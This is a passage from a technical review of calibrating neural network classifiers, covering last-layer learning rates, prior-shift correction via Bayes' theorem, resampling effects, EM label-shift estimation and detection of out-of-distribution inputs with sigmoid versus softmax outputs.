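| Focal loss | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.365 | 0.293 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

Focal loss worsened calibration on Covertype, where ordinary training was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling only partly corrected this. Neighbourhood smoothing kept its lead on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, so it must have improved more than overall confidence. It also raised accuracy in most of the tests. Its advantage on Covertype was tiny.

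### Training the network and the correction together

In October 2026, Kalampalikis and colleagues proposed training the correction alongside the network, on the same data and with the same cross-entropy loss. The only difference from ordinary training is the correction's step size, which is smaller than that of the rest of the network. They derive this from a game in which one player commits to a move and the other adapts quickly to it, though they have no guarantee that their procedure reaches the best solution.

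The correction can be a temperature or a matrix, but the simplest version adds no parameters and treats the network's own last layer as the correction. In practice, this means training the network as usual, but with a smaller step size for the last layer. This needs no separate calibration set, although choosing the step size would normally still require held-out data.

They trained ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on three image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

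| Method | Cross-entropy, SVHN | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.98 | 65.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.58 | 65.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.78 | 65.0% |
| Slower last layer | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 70.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the slower last layer did no better than temperature scaling, and matrix scaling after training reached a cross-entropy of 0.28. The large gain on CIFAR-100 comes partly from higher accuracy, and the original network was weak. Horowitz and Gal's ResNet-50 had a cross-entropy of 0.88 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, which is better than any CIFAR-100 result in this table. With a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the slower last layer and temperature scaling each lowered the cross-entropy from 0.81 to 0.76.

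Another test used photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Recalibrating after training requires a separate correction for each attribute. The slower last layer lowered the average cross-entropy from 0.23 to 0.21 and raised accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8%. Temperature scaling gave a cross-entropy of 0.24, slightly worse than no correction, and label smoothing gave 0.35.

If how fast the last layer learns affects calibration, the choice between one sigmoid output and two softmax outputs could matter, because the last layer learns more slowly with a single sigmoid at the same step size. Kalampalikis and colleagues did not compare these designs, and a developer can slow the last layer in either design by changing the step size.

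## What happens when the data change or an input fits no class?

The corrections in the previous section assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. In practice, this source can change. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes several kinds of change, including these:

- Prior probability shift: the class frequencies change, but the inputs within each class look the same. A disease becomes rarer, for example, while the symptoms of those who have it stay the same.
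- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps its class probabilities.
- Concept shift: the relation between inputs and classes changes, as when a website adopts a new definition of harmful content.

A simple formula corrects for changed class frequencies. Concept shift is hard to correct without new labels. Covariate shift can spoil the calibration of a real network, though it would not affect one whose outputs were the true probabilities for every input. Suppose that half the inputs with an output of 0.7 have a true probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. If the inputs with a true probability of 0.8 stop arriving, only about 60% of the inputs with an output of 0.7 will belong to the class.

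### Correcting for new class frequencies

By Bayes' theorem, P(class k | x) equals P(x | class k) × P(class k) / P(x). Let πₖ be the frequency of class k in the training data and πₖ′ its frequency in use. If P(x | class k) stays the same, we can replace the old frequency with the new one by multiplying the output qₖ by πₖ′/πₖ. P(x) also changes, but by the same factor for every class, so dividing by the sum takes care of it:

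qₖ′ = qₖ(πₖ′/πₖ) / Σ qⱼ(πⱼ′/πⱼ)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives this formula and calls it well known. Richard and Lippmann had already recommended the same calculation and noted that the new frequencies can come from data that include no network inputs, such as health statistics or word counts.

In a softmax network, the correction adds ln(πₖ′/πₖ) to each logit. With a single sigmoid, it adds one constant:

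ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients outputs 0.9 for "sick", but only 1% of the patients it is used on are sick. Correcting for this adds ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.60, to the logit, which falls from 2.20 to −2.40. The probability falls from 0.9 to 0.083. Counting patients gives the same answer. An output of 0.9 on balanced data means that this output is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy. Suppose 9% of the sick and 1% of the healthy get it. Among 10,000 patients, that is 9 of the 100 sick and 99 of the 9,900 healthy, so the probability that a patient with this output is sick is 9/108, or 0.083.

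The correction requires calibrated outputs, and it can magnify errors near 1. In this example, it changes an output of 0.99 to 0.50. If the output on balanced data should have been 0.97, the corrected value should be 0.25, so an error of 0.02 grows to 0.25.

Platt scaling with a slope of 1 makes exactly this correction, but temperature scaling cannot. A developer with labelled data from the new source can therefore fit the Platt intercept directly.

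### Separate sigmoids

When class proportions change, independent sigmoid outputs cannot in general be corrected separately as if each were a two-class problem. The "rest" class for each output is a mixture of all the other classes, and that mixture changes when their relative proportions do.

Suppose the training data are 50% stars, 25% galaxies and 25% quasars, and the new data are 50% stars, 45% galaxies and 5% quasars. For one object, the sigmoids give probabilities of 0.6 for star, 0.3 for galaxy and 0.1 for quasar, which are correct for the old data.

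| Class | Original output | Sigmoids corrected one at a time | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Galaxy | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Quasar | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Correcting the star output alone leaves it unchanged, because stars are as common as before. But the true probability of a star has fallen, because galaxies have become more common and the object resembles a galaxy more than a quasar. The separately corrected outputs also add up to 1.13 instead of 1.

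Correcting one sigmoid output alone is exact if the other classes keep their relative proportions. If stars fell to 20% while galaxies and quasars rose to 40% each, the star output would correctly become 0.27. Correcting the galaxy output separately would give a wrong value, because the ratio of stars to quasars has changed. With three or more mutually exclusive classes, separate corrections are exact for every class only if no frequency has changed. Applying the formula to all the outputs together avoids this error, and works for sigmoids as well as softmax if the original outputs are the class probabilities.

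### Resampled and reweighted training data

Developers often change the class frequencies deliberately. When one class is rare, they may discard cases of the common class (undersampling), repeat cases of the rare one (oversampling) or give the rare class more weight in the loss. SMOTE, another popular method, creates artificial cases of the rare class at points between real ones.

All of these raise the output for the rare class. If its cases have weight w in the cross-entropy, the expected loss for an input with true probability p is −w p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when

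q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

Multiplying one class's loss by a weight w multiplies the odds of that class in the ideal output by w. If the class has a frequency of 1% and w is 99, an input with a true probability of 0.083 gets an ideal output of 0.9, the same as after training on balanced classes. Subtracting ln w from the logit reverses this change.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Goorbergh and colleagues in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. None of the methods improved the ranking of cases, and moving the decision threshold instead gave the same balance between sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases correctly identified). The review also describes 1,566 models built on four health databases, where oversampling and undersampling generally didn't improve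 the ranking and led to overestimated risks. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-evaluated published clinical prediction tasks and found that the Brier score often got worse after resampling. It advises against routine rebalancing when people need the probabilities.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared the methods on five datasets, using two kinds of classifier built from decision trees. The average ECE was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. These classifiers are not neural networks, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

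The worst case was a dataset in which only 1.4% of cases were positive. Undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the training set shrinking to about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of that size gave 0.397. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of the changed class frequencies. A classifier that learned nothing from balanced data, however much there was, would always output 0.5 and have an ECE of about 0.49 here.

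Liu also found that the frequency correction repaired the damage to calibration from undersampling but not from SMOTE. This fits the derivation, because random undersampling preserves the distribution of inputs within each class, whereas SMOTE changes it by adding synthetic inputs. Platt scaling lowered the ECE after SMOTE to 0.021, but Liu did not recalibrate the classifiers trained without resampling, so the result gives no reason to prefer SMOTE followed by recalibration. Recalibration may not always be enough, since a 2025 simulation study in the review found miscalibration from resampling that it could not repair.

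### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

The new class frequencies are often unknown, but one can estimate them from the network's outputs on new unlabelled data, again assuming that the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed.

Take a network trained on balanced classes that outputs either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is calibrated, 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones get 0.9. In the new data, 26% of cases get 0.9. If π′ is the new frequency of the positive class, then

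0.9π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) = 0.26

and π′ is 0.20. This is the confusion matrix method, which uses only the network's decisions and its known error rates.

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative based on expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data. It starts from the old frequencies, corrects every output for the current frequencies, takes the average corrected output for each class as that class's new frequency, and repeats the last two steps. In the example, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.31, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21, then settles at 0.20. Stopping at 0.31 would overestimate the frequency, because the first average uses uncorrected outputs, which still reflect the balanced training data.

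Both methods were tested on three medical datasets. The networks were trained on 50 cases of each class and then classified data in which one class made up 20% of the cases.

| Dataset | EM estimate of the 20% | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

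EM estimated the class frequencies better than the confusion matrix did on two of the three datasets, though the accuracies after correction were similar. On artificial data, reducing the training set from 1,000 cases to 100 made the outputs much less accurate, but EM's estimate for a class that made up 20% of the cases rose only from about 22% to 25%. Saerens and colleagues measured accuracy after the correction, not calibration.

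Correcting for a change that has not happened can do slight harm, so the paper also gives a likelihood ratio test for whether the frequencies have changed. On the artificial data, the test detected every real change and raised no false alarms in ten runs without a change.

According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM now works best when developers first recalibrate the network with a method that corrects bias towards particular classes. The paper also notes that EM is guaranteed to find the true class frequencies only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts EM to inputs that arrive one at a time.

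A more serious limitation is that these methods assume every change in the outputs comes from a change in class frequencies. Suppose the classes in the example are still balanced, but a new camera makes positive cases harder to recognise, so that 50% of positive and 2% of negative cases get an output of 0.9. As before, 26% of all cases get 0.9, so both methods estimate that 20% of cases are positive, when the true figure is 50%. The correction then lowers outputs that were already too low. Detecting this mistake requires labels or knowledge of how the data changed.

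### Inputs that fit no class

A network trained to recognise leaf diseases may receive a photograph of a car. The correct probability for every disease is zero, but softmax outputs must add up to one. With logits of −4, −5 and −6, the softmax outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Separate sigmoids turn the same logits into 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002, and these low values could serve as a warning that no class fits. Dividing them by their sum gives 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09, which removes the warning, so a program that does this should also keep the original outputs.

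Richard and Lippmann suggested rejecting an input when all its outputs fall below a threshold. This works for ambiguous inputs with either design, but a softmax output of 0.5 for each of two classes may mean that the input could belong to either class or that it belongs to neither.

The training loss doesn't guarantee low sigmoid outputs for unknown inputs, because the training data contain none, so the network has to extrapolate, as Sarle argued. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, explain why sigmoids might extrapolate better than a softmax. When the true class has a logit of 10 and the others 3 and 2, the softmax gives the wrong classes less than 0.001 each, so training hardly changes their logits. The sigmoids for those classes are 0.95 and 0.88, so training keeps lowering their logits. Each sigmoid therefore learns more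 about what does not belong to its class. That may help with unknown inputs that resemble the other known classes, but less with inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### Corrupted images

In 2020, Padhy, Nado and colleagues compared separate sigmoids with a softmax under covariate shift in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy and ECE on test images with up to 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The sigmoids were about as accurate as the softmax and had a lower ECE, especially on badly corrupted images. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The paper presents these results as plots, and the comparison does not include temperature scaling, which removed most of the sigmoids' advantage on clean images in Kornblith and colleagues' experiment.

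Padhy and colleagues also tried a variant in which each class has a learned centre among the network's features. If d is the distance from an input's features to the centre, the output is

2/(1 + exp(d))

The output for a class is 1 at its centre, 0.24 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 5, so features far from every centre give low outputs. The variant had the lowest ECE on the corrupted CIFAR images, but on ImageNet it had difficulty matching the softmax's accuracy. The suggested reason is that with 1,000 classes, even a batch of 4,096 training images contains only a few images of each class, which makes the centres hard to learn.

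A softmax over distances did badly on CIFAR-10. Its confidences were always too low, so its ECE improved as corruption lowered its accuracy, much as it did for Hekler and colleagues' newer networks.

### Detecting unknown inputs

A common test mixes known and unknown inputs and measures the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC measures ranking, so a good AUROC does not imply good calibration.

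Two studies add to the results of Padhy and colleagues. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a small image network to sort apple leaves into five classes, four of them diseases, and then tested it on images of flowers, cars and textures. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) took a network trained on CIFAR-10, retrained only its last layer with sigmoids, and mixed corrupted test images with corrupted images of house numbers from SVHN.

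| Study | Known inputs | Unknown inputs | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.703 | 0.893 |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.845 |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.642 | 0.670 |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Shah | Apple leaves | Flowers | 0.415 | 0.794 |
| Shah | Apple leaves | Cars | 0.482 | 0.751 |
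| Shah | Apple leaves | Textures | 0.775 | 0.844 |
| Li and Shelhamer | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted SVHN | 0.779 | 0.806 |

Sigmoids did better in every row, with little or no loss of accuracy on the known classes. The gain was large for most of the networks with five or ten classes and close to zero for the one with 100. The distance-based variant had a low ECE, but its AUROC was lower than the softmax's in all four of its tests. It gave low confidence both to unknown images and to known images that it misclassified, which helps avoid errors but doesn't separate the two groups.

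Sigmoid outputs can detect unknown inputs better than a softmax and still miss most of them. False positives are usually measured as the share of unknown inputs that pass at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. In Shah's test with flowers, this share was 100% for the softmax and 74.5% for the sigmoids. Fine-tuning the softmax network with 1,600 unrelated images as examples of unknown inputs reduced the share to 21.2% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. This method trains a score called the energy, computed from the sum of the exponentials of the logits, to separate known from unknown inputs. Without this training, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.404 on flowers, no better than the ordinary softmax confidence. One likely reason is that the softmax loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy depends on.

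Li and Shelhamer show that whether a softmax or sigmoids work better can depend on how a program computes confidence from the outputs. They adapted a network to unlabeled test images by making its predictions more certain, and chose the confidence threshold that gave the best average of accuracy on known images and rejection of unknown ones. When they used the largest output as the confidence, this average was 62.0% with the softmax and 74.8% with sigmoids. When they used entropy, which takes all the outputs into account, it was 65.0% with the softmax and 61.4% with sigmoids.

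*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) tests a more modern network, the largest of the Meta DINOv3 versions it compares. It keeps the network's features fixed and trains a last layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. This layer detected unknown images better than a softmax with temperature scaling. On known images from CIFAR-10, it had a lower log loss than both of the other methods tested. On CIFAR-100 it did worst of the three, with a log loss of 0.203, while the scaled softmax reached 0.188. The layer also estimates the uncertainty of its weights, so the separate outputs may not be the only cause of these differences.

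### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks use hidden units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. If we multiply an input by a growing number α, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes linearly with α. Ulmer and Cinà describe a 2019 proof by Hein and colleagues that the softmax then usually gives one class a probability near 1. They extend the analysis to averages of several networks and show that, under mild conditions, these also settle at a fixed level of certainty instead of becoming less certain as α grows.

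Sigmoids have the same problem. Suppose the three logits far from the data are 0.5α − 1, 0.2α and −0.3α. At α = 20 they are 9, 4 and −6. The softmax gives the first class 0.993, while the sigmoids give the first two classes 0.9999 and 0.98. If the logits are divided by a temperature above 1, the outputs still get this high, but at a larger α.

*SLOVA* addresses this with the score described earlier, which is high only when one output is high and all the others are low. In this example, the score is 0.9999 × 0.018 × 0.998, or about 0.018. The score is also low when all the sigmoid outputs are low.

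The paper supports this with a theorem about distant inputs, where each sigmoid approaches either 0 or 1. If both are equally likely and the sigmoids are independent, the probability that at least one of ten is high is 99.9%, so the largest output is nearly always misleading. The chance that exactly one is high is 10 in 1,024, or about 1%, not 1 in 1,024 as the paper states, because any of the ten could be the high one. Real sigmoids are not independent, however, and the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size. Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem has little bearing on an ordinary photograph of an unknown object.

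Experiments are therefore more informative. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, these are the average confidences on unknown images, where lower is better:

| Unknown images | Softmax | SLOVA |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.644 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.640 |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 0.738 | 0.566 |
| ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.180 |

An average confidence of 0.64 on house numbers is still far too high. The figure for ImageNet may be low partly because its images were 224 pixels wide, while all the others were 32. *SLOVA* also used random noise labelled "none" to calibrate its score, an advantage the plain softmax did not have. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, *SLOVA*'s overall results were statistically indistinguishable from those of temperature scaling, and averaging several networks gave the best results.

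Jang and Kim (2021), in *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition*, give each class its own small network with a hidden layer and a sigmoid. They combine the outputs by subtracting the average logit of the other classes from the logit of the predicted class. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, their method's average F1 score over the known classes and "unknown" was 0.836, compared with 0.645 for a softmax and 0.756 for an earlier method with ordinary sigmoids.

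Adding a constant to every logit does not change this score. Logits of −4, −5 and −6 score 1.5, and so do 5, 4 and 3. The score therefore does not reflect whether all the outputs are low, although the usual argument for sigmoids is that they can all be low when an input fits no class. The score can still separate known from unknown inputs if the gaps between logits are much larger for known inputs, which sigmoid training encourages. A similar score could also be computed from the logits of a softmax network.

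### A separate class for unknown inputs

Developers can also add an output for "none of these" and train it on examples that fit no class. Shah did this with the 1,600 unrelated images and reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on flowers, cars and textures, none of which were in the training data as such. The method depends on having training examples that resemble the unknown inputs the network will later receive.

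The new output also depends on how common those examples were in training. They made up about 16% of Shah's training images. If only 1% of inputs fit no class once the network is in use, the frequency correction turns an output of 0.5 for "none" into 0.05. The correction assumes that future unknown inputs look like the training examples. That assumption is much less safe for "none" than for a disease or a kind of star.
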